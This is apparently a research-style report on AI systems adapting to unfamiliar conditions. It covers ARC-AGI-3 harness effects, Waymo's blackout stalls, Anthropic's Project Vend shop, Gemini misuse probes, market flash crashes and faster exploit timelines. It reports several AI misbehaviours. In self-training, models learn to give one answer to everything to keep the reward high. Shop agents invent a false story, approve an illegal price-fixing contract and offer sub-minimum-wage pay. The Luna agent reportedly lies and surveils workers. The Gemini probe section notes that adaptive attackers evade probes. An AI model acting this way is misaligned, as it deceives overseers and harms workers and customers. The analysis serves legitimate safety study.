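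In a 2023 paper, Press and colleagues tested such methods on very long streams of pictures with slowly changing distortions. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. The paper's own method, RDumb, returns the model to its original weights at regular intervals, and it did as well as the leading methods or better. Earlier, shorter tests had missed the problem, much as an observer might think a population is adapting successfully while its lag is still growing.

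A reset removes useful updates along with bad ones. It also works only while the original weights remain a good starting point. If conditions have changed a lot since training, it restores an outdated model.

Forgetting in neural networks is an older problem. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. It quickly lost the first skill while learning the second, because both depended on the same weights. Similarly, as SEAL worked through a series of passages, new updates gradually damaged what it had learned from earlier passages.

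One remedy is to train a model on its own answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues put a demonstration of a new skill into a model's input and used the result to train the same model to work without the demonstration. The model changed less than in ordinary training and learned several skills in turn without losing earlier ones. The method moves a skill from temporary in-context learning into the weights, but it depends on the model already being able to use the demonstration in its input.

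Storing notes avoids damage to a model's weights, but the notes can lose useful information when the model rewrites them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a model that repeatedly rewrote its notes on how to use a set of apps. One rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. Adding and editing separate entries instead of rewriting everything largely prevented this, but without reliable feedback, notes could still make the model worse.

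The most serious failures come from a misleading reward signal. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues had models answer each mathematics problem many times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. Accuracy rose at first, since the most common answer was often right. With prolonged training, the models learned to give the same answer to every problem, which kept the reward high while accuracy collapsed. The learning process itself produced this misdirected competence, and anyone monitoring only the reward would have missed it.

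### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, are the best-known measure of how well AI systems pick up unfamiliar skills. François Chollet created them to reward learning a new rule over recalling an old one. Scores on the first version rose slowly, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the official cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles, so the format was familiar even though the test puzzles were new.

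ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same type. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. In both versions, the solver receives all the information at the start. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts them with ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to adapt as it acts.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. People can solve every game, although OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

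When the test launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one run and 99.9% in another, both on games that developers can't download. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the runs differed mainly in the harness, the software that passes each frame of a game to the model and sends back its actions. The runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, maximum for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%, but this made little difference. With the harness from the higher-scoring run, Astra still scored 98.6% at maximum effort.

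The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the record when the record gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
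|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the official harness deleted the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved and a summary replaced the deleted messages.

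The mismatch here affects how the models adapt. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. But preserving hidden reasoning can't explain the whole gain, because Astra went from 35.2% to 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, when it presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve. A fuller record of the game probably accounts for much of the gain.

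Critics object to how people have used the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. OpenAI replies that the settings match how people actually use its products. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels, because they measure different things.

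TNW's headline is overstated, because the adapter kept a record but the model still had to work out each game. People also remember a game from one move to the next, so the higher score is a reasonable basis for comparing Astra with people. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The 36-point gap at maximum effort shows that a capable learner can lose much of its ability when it can't keep what it has learned.

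Other models may also gain from better memory. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands measured this itself, so it is weaker evidence than a score ARC Prize has verified. For Astra, EconoTimes was still reporting 62.7% and 99.9% on 28 October 2026.

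Astra also learned efficiently. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a planner and a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

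These results are strong evidence that AI systems can learn unfamiliar tasks during use. They are weaker evidence of how systems handle unforeseen conditions, because developers could study public sample games beforehand, though practice on those isn't enough by itself. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in the associated competition found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict scores on the hidden ones. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize declines to call Astra artificial general intelligence, partly because the test lacks the complexity of the real world.

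### Feedback, errors and time

Adaptation worked best in these experiments when a system got quick, accurate feedback on its performance. In ARC-AGI-3, every action immediately produces a new frame, and a wrong guess wastes only a few moves.

An invented example shows how much slow feedback can raise a system's error rate. Suppose a system approves loans and needs the outcomes of 20 cases to learn which applicants will repay. It is wrong half the time before it learns and 5% of the time afterwards. If the pattern of repayment changes every 1,000 cases and outcomes arrive immediately, the system is wrong in 5.9% of cases overall. If each outcome arrives 300 cases late, it is wrong in 19.4%. If the delay stays the same but the pattern changes every 300 cases, every outcome describes a pattern that no longer applies, and the system never catches up. A faster learning algorithm wouldn't help,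 because the delay comes from waiting for outcomes.

More feedback can make up for random errors, as Demir and Doğan found with noisy examples, but not for a consistent bias. If a lender's AI system learns from records that count a loan as repaid whenever the borrower takes out a new loan to cover it, more records will make risky borrowers look safer. The system needs a check that its own decisions can't influence, such as an audit of what happened to the money.

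Errors made during learning also have to be recoverable. The loan system makes about ten mistakes while it learns each pattern. If each mistake had a one-in-ten chance of causing irreversible damage, the system would have only a 35% chance of making all ten without causing such damage. Developers can let a system make its early mistakes in a simulation, but what it learns there will help only if the simulation resembles the new conditions. They would have to build that simulation before anyone has seen those conditions.

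## AI systems in use outside their tested conditions

Unlike the systems that played ARC-AGI-3, self-driving cars and AI shopkeepers work among unpredictable people, and they can block an ambulance or lose money when they make mistakes. Companies choose much of what they publish about these systems, so the records are less complete than laboratory results, but a few cases are detailed enough to judge.

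### Driving in new cities and countries

In January 2025, Lehman's team doubted that a driving system trained only in the United States could manage on British roads without further training (zero-shot). Two months later, the London company Wayve reported a test in the opposite direction. According to UKTN (2025), its software adapted to American roads and traffic laws after 500 hours of driving there. Autonomous Vehicle International adds that Wayve collected the data over eight weeks and that performance approached the British level.

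A person driving an hour a day would take about 16 months to reach 500 hours. That is very little driving data for a machine, but an American visitor to Britain has to cope in the first hour. The result therefore shows fast adaptation but does not resolve Lehman's doubt. The local data seem to have mattered, because EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that pass rates on new scenarios rose significantly as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours.

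Wayve has since claimed zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. One of its investors, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, uses "zero-shot" to mean that Wayve did no fine-tuning for the particular city, and reports that the training data came from over 70 countries. A system trained on plenty of Japanese driving but none from Minato faces a much smaller change than one trained on no driving from Japan. Many of the cities weren't new even in the narrower sense of being absent from the training data. In slides on Wayve's tour of test cities, Fabris separates places with no training data from places where partners had supplied a little, and at most 47% of the cities had none.

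EVMagz reports that the drives in Japan were successful from the first day, and that optimization then improved performance there by up to 275%. The gain in Britain was up to 150%, so a large part of the improvement in Japan probably had nothing to do with adapting to a new country.

All these figures come from Wayve or its backers, and the test cars had a person at the wheel. Outsiders can't judge the figures without knowing how often that person took over in each city. In August 2026, Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* still listed public trials in London with Uber as "coming soon".

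Waymo, by contrast, maps each city in detail and tests there with human drivers before it carries passengers without them. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo has over 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and provides about 500,000 paid trips a week. Waymo plans to expand to London and Tokyo, but with this much preparation, driving there wouldn't test zero-shot driving either.

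Waymo's record is easier to check because cities keep their own records. Fast Company read hundreds of pages from public agencies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. Police in Austin described cars that failed to stop for school buses, didn't recognise funeral processions and drove into streets the police had closed. These reports show which situations cause trouble but not how often, because nobody recorded the times the cars handled them correctly. Waymo says its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is consistent with these reports. The San Francisco mayor's office now believes the cars do well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones.

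### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions or in the middle of them.

Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But when a car's software was uncertain, it could request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go, and the car waited until someone answered. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

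According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help.

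Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark lights, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have gone ahead without one. The driving software mostly worked, but the arrangement for handling its uncertain cases failed.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The waiting cars also block others, which may then request help too. The check was a suitable safeguard for a small fleet with scattered faults, but it became an obstacle once the fleet had grown and many faults occurred at the same time.

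*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to spend time moving another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because its cars were still on the streets.

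SFMTA says it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, and it thinks the incidents are undercounted because staff were too busy to record them. There is also no comparable count of human drivers who blocked junctions that evening. The ambulance delay is easier to attribute to the stranded cars, since a human driver would normally have moved.

Waymo then changed the system around the driving software. Its staff now get an alert when requests from cars about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a district as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason the lights are off and reduces the number of requests they send. The company also told city supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency.

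It is unclear whether this is enough. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 how it would protect riders during disruptions, and approved an expansion in August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut, but Commission staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. The staff judged whether a written safety plan met the rules, without testing the plan on a street.

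Other disruptions have since affected Waymo's fleet. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) also mentions an earlier software recall over flooded roads. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo reduced its fleet in advance because heavy rain was forecast, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. Reducing the fleet presumably left fewer cars at risk of being stranded. None of these events directly tests the blackout changes, because dead traffic lights weren't the problem.

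### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, baskets and an iPad for payment, and staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It kept notes because the full record of the shop was too long for it to read at once.

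The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When someone pointed out that employees were nearly all of its customers, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspects that many of these errors came from training the model to be helpful. A chatbot should usually help whoever asks, but a customer who asks for a discount has interests that partly conflict with the shop's. On this account, the shop is a case of misdirected competence, in which a habit that training rewarded lost the shop money. The explanation fits the free gifts well, but it doesn't explain why Claudius passed up $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, since selling them would have been both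 helpful and profitable.

One episode has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot's normal work. On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It went back to normal after producing a false story that someone had modified it for an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but cites it as an example of how unpredictable models can be when they run for a long time.

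Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared and the shop had opened branches in New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, neither trained specifically to keep a shop, had replaced the older model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers and check prices with a web browser.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. This is plausible, but many changes overlapped, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of haggling.

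A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

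Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, which a 1958 US law forbids. An employee who knew the law stopped them. Claudius also tried to hire a customer as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. The agents handled ordinary sales well but were easy to mislead or lead into trouble when someone made an unusual request.

Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco in 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, needless orders, mainly for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). The Retail Owners Institute reports early revenue of only $2,000 and quotes one of the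 founders as saying that Luna could do each task separately but perhaps lacked something more strategic.

A few weeks of sales are not enough to judge any new shop. The reports about staff are more worrying. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan, though an AI system wrote that summary from news reports. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs built in protections for the workers.

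### A safeguard trained on short prompts

Safeguards, like the AI systems they protect, can be mismatched to the conditions they are used in. Google DeepMind wanted to detect people trying to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. Having another language model read every request is expensive, so it used probes, which are small classifiers that work on the numbers a model already computes internally as it reads. This means a probe costs almost nothing to run.

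Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on the long ones that real users often send. Many probes average a score over the whole text, so a harmful passage affects the result less as the surrounding text grows. These probes had learned what harmful requests look like, but their method of combining the evidence suited only short texts.

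Training on long texts would have cost over ten times as much, so the researchers instead designed probes that rely on the highest scores in a text or in a short stretch of it. These probes did better on long prompts without being trained on any. The redesign addressed length, but good performance across different kinds of input also required varied training data, including conversations with several turns.

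The best arrangement used a probe for the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has deployed probes of this kind. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods only partly handle conversations and attempts to trick the model, and do little against an attacker who keeps adapting. A fixed probe can work against known attacks and still miss new ones, as KataGo's defences failed against newly trained opponents.

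### More data, redesign and human help

| Problem | What helped | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve's software on American roads | 500 hours of American driving | More data |
| Waymo's cars waiting at dark lights | Blackout warnings for cars and staff | Redesign |
| Waymo's cars stranded in traffic | Workers who fetched them | Human help |
| Claudius selling below cost | Visible costs, required price checks and newer models | Mostly redesign |
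| Claudius accepting an illegal contract | An employee who knew the law | Human help |
| Probes on long prompts | A new way of combining scores | Redesign |
| Probes on conversations | More varied training examples | More data, with partial success |

As with Zhao's letter puzzles, more data helped when developers knew what was missing and could get examples of it. Wayve, for example, knew in advance that its system would have to drive in America.

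Redesign worked when the parts of a system no longer suited each other. More practice at crossing dark junctions might have made Waymo's cars less likely to request help, but it wouldn't have shortened the queue for those that still did. Someone had to notice that the checks no longer suited the size of the fleet. In all these cases people noticed only after trouble had started, although in principle a system can be redesigned before then.

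When something unexpected happened, human help was usually the only remedy available at the time. It is the most relevant remedy for unprecedented conditions because people can deal with problems nobody listed in advance. But it is slow and its capacity is fixed, so it is likely to run short when many things go wrong at once.

### What the records leave out

*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Waymo declined to tell the regulator publicly how many of its cars had stalled. Waymo released the number three weeks later. At a hearing in March, it still wouldn't disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Without those two figures, the city can't work out how large a disruption the fleet could handle. Anthropic was much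 more open about its shop, but it had set the shop up to find failures, and hardly any of its income depended on the shop's sales.

Backup staff can also make a system look more capable than it is. Waymo reports that over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That figure would include a car that waited ten minutes for a remote worker's approval before driving off. SFCTA separately counts at least 63 stops that ended with someone fetching the car, but the published totals don't distinguish cars that needed an answer from cars that were only stuck in traffic. Claudius's profits are a similarly weak measure of skill, because employees stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward dealings with customers.

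### Many copies of one system

Drivers differ in experience and temperament, so they seldom all make the same mistake at once, but cars with the same software may well. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help in 1% of all minutes, and 25 workers can each help one car at a time. If the cars need help independently, about ten need it in a typical minute, and more than 25 need it in fewer than one minute in 50,000. If a single cause makes them all need help together, 975 cars have to wait in, on average, one minute in a hundred. The average number of cars needing help is the same in both cases, so months of ordinary service could make 25 workers seem like plenty.

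The San Francisco power outage was a mild version of this. The engineer Philip Koopman told Mexico Business News (*California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*) that so many cars sent requests for help at once that they overwhelmed the capacity to respond. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Workers may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

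Having one AI system check another also works less well when the two share weaknesses. If an agent and its checker each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both, but if they run on the same model and miss the same errors, 10% do. Claudius and its chief executive were closer to the second case when they both approved the onion contract. The Gemini probe and the language model behind it must have made some different mistakes, because combining them reduced the error.

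After the first phase of the shop, Anthropic warned that failures could cascade if many agents built on similar models went wrong for similar reasons. A market of such agents would have little of the variety that lets some of Alchian's travellers find petrol because they take different roads. Using models from different companies may reduce the danger, but by less than the number of models suggests if they learned from much the same data.

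Cars running identical software have one large advantage over human drivers, who must each learn a lesson separately. Once Waymo had worked out how to handle a blackout, it could send the change to every car. A faulty update would spread just as easily, so it is safer to try a change on a few cars first, but an emergency may not allow time for that.

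## Incidents in which human-speed institutions met machine-speed systems

Many rules work only because people act slowly or because the actions open to them are expensive. American police have long been free to follow a car on public roads without a warrant, which did little harm to privacy when following one suspect for a month took a team of officers. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had put a GPS tracker on a car and recorded its movements for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the main protection against such long surveillance had been its cost rather than the law.

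Public consultations also rely on the effort of writing to a regulator, which limits the number of letters and suggests that the writer cares. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7 million that one student had generated with software. The procedure had not changed, but the regulator could no longer use the number of comments to judge how many people cared.

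Oversight also depends on time. A notice period gives someone a chance to stop a decision before it does damage, but only if the damage takes longer than the period. Stock markets are a good place to study damage that happens faster, because computers took over much of the trading early and exchanges keep detailed records of orders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and released a full reconstruction on 30 September, nearly five months later. The reconstruction, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists with their preliminary findings, centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies.

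| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt the E-mini for five seconds |
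| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand.

High volume usually means that many people are willing to buy. Here it was a misleading cue, because high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then pass contracts around until the volume doubles, the program sells 1,800, even though no new investor has arrived.

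The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check for errors. Each pause was sensible by itself, but so many programs paused at about 2:45 that some shares had almost no buyers left. A few trades went through at one cent or $100,000, placeholder prices at which dealers had never expected to trade. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them afterwards.

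The exchanges already had circuit breakers, rules that halt the whole market after a large fall. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the first trigger was a fall of 10%, and the market fell by only 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

The fund's sale may not fully explain the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. Some analysts think it very unlikely that his orders caused it. The effect of the five-second halt is also uncertain. Prices stopped falling at the halt, which suggests that a very short pause can be enough to stop a crash, but buyers may have been about to return anyway.

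### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and stopped when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares to another part of its software and didn't retest the old program, which was still on its servers.

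In late July 2012 Knight began installing new software that reused the old program's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff emails that named the old program. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

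Before the opening, Knight had also received 212 customer orders meant for the opening auction. Once the market opened, the eighth server kept trading on these orders because it didn't register that they had already been filled. It made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. According to the SEC order, they then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well. Going back to the previous version is normally a good response to a bad update, but here it spread the fault.

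Knight's staff had an hour and a half before trading began in which reading a single email might have prevented the loss, so slowness alone doesn't explain it. The system's speed made an ordinary oversight ruinous. Once trading began, only an automatic control could have kept the loss small. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that would stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate the account would have passed its limit in about one second.

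The SEC (2013) also found that Knight had mostly used its reviews to check that existing controls worked as intended, and had not sufficiently considered how the router might fail. This resembles a competency trap because Knight maintained familiar safeguards while neglecting one it needed.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers can go out of date as share prices rise. The first ones, introduced after the crash of October 1987, halted trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points in a day, which was about 12% in 1988. By October 1997, when a halt first occurred, the trigger had been raised to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much more that this was a fall of only 4.5%. Regulators then set the triggers as percentages instead of points.

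Within about five weeks of the flash crash, the exchanges began testing a five-minute pause for individual shares whose prices moved too far. A more refined system, called limit up-limit down, took longer. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes price bands based on prices over the previous five minutes, set at 5% either way for the shares of most large companies and 10% for others. No trade can take place outside the band. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* explains that trading pauses for five minutes if it can't resume inside the band within 15 seconds.

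The exchanges filed this plan in April 2011, the SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012, and it began operating in April 2013, 35 months after the crash. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made it permanent. When a share reaches its limit, the episode ends within five seconds more than 90% of the time. Computers therefore resolve nearly all of these episodes, and the longer pause gives people time to deal with the rest.

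On 24 August 2015, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 traded at least 10% below the previous day's close in the first 15 minutes of trading, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*. Trading in some securities paused repeatedly because they reopened at inaccurate prices. The exchanges changed the reopening procedure in November 2017, more than two years later.

Regulators also lowered the market fall that triggers a market-wide halt from 10% to 7% and shortened the first halt to 15 minutes. The new rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped in time, although a few thousand options trades still went through. The SEC concluded that the halts worked as designed and did no apparent harm, but that the evidence on whether they calmed the market was inconclusive.

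Price limits would have done little to stop Knight's trading, since only 37 of the 154 stocks it traded that morning moved by more than 10%. Knight lacked an internal circuit breaker, although the SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring such controls.

### The case for batch auctions

Circuit breakers do not change the race for speed between halts. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the race results from a flaw in how exchanges work. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a firm can profit from being a millionth of a second ahead. In 2010 a company finished a cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut a signal's round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds.

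Suppose a dealer offers to sell shares in an index fund at $100, and a price change in Chicago then makes them worth $100.10. The dealer sends a message to withdraw the offer, while nine other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, one of the nine orders arrives before the withdrawal 90% of the time, and the dealer loses 10 cents a share. Dealers protect themselves by charging everyone else more to trade. Between 2005 and 2011, investment in speed cut the typical time available to exploit one such price difference from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit hardly changed.

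Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then processing them together at a single price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the dealer then has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, the firms trying to buy have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $100.10. Programmers would also have less reason to leave out safety checks to save time.

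This is a convincing argument about wasted investment and the cost of trading, but it is less relevant to crashes. Batch auctions wouldn't have stopped a fund from selling for 20 minutes or a faulty server from sending orders for 45 minutes. Exchanges haven't moved toward batch auctions either. Taiwan's stock exchange used them for many years but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

### Software flaws and the 90-day window

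Computer security has a similar race, but no exchange can halt it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, so that the maker has time to write a fix, called a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, made 90 days a common standard. From 2021 it allowed up to 30 more days for users to install the patch.

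The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* sets out four assumptions that the security researcher Himanshu Anand sees behind this practice:

- nobody else has probably found the flaw
- anyone who does find it will take a while
- the maker has a head start
- attackers need days or weeks to work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw

Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. In another case, with a language model's help, he turned a published patch into a working attack in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced specialists days.

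These are one researcher's examples, and statistics on the wider trend are hard to compare. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's figures, in which the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. A negative figure means attacks began, on average, before there was a patch, as Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* also explains. Most of this fall came before language models were much good at writing attacks, so AI can't be its main cause.

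The most dramatic figures come from the website Zero Day Clock. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports that the site's average time from discovery to attack fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. This probably exaggerates the change, because the site counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used. A flaw from spring 2026 that they first use in 2027 is still missing from the average, while slow attacks on flaws from 2021 have had years to appear. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows a smaller drop, from 8.5 days to 5, in the median time before a flaw appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Rapid7 also found confirmed attacks on only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, though that was at least eight times the rate in 2022.

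Defenders are much slower by any of these measures. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using.

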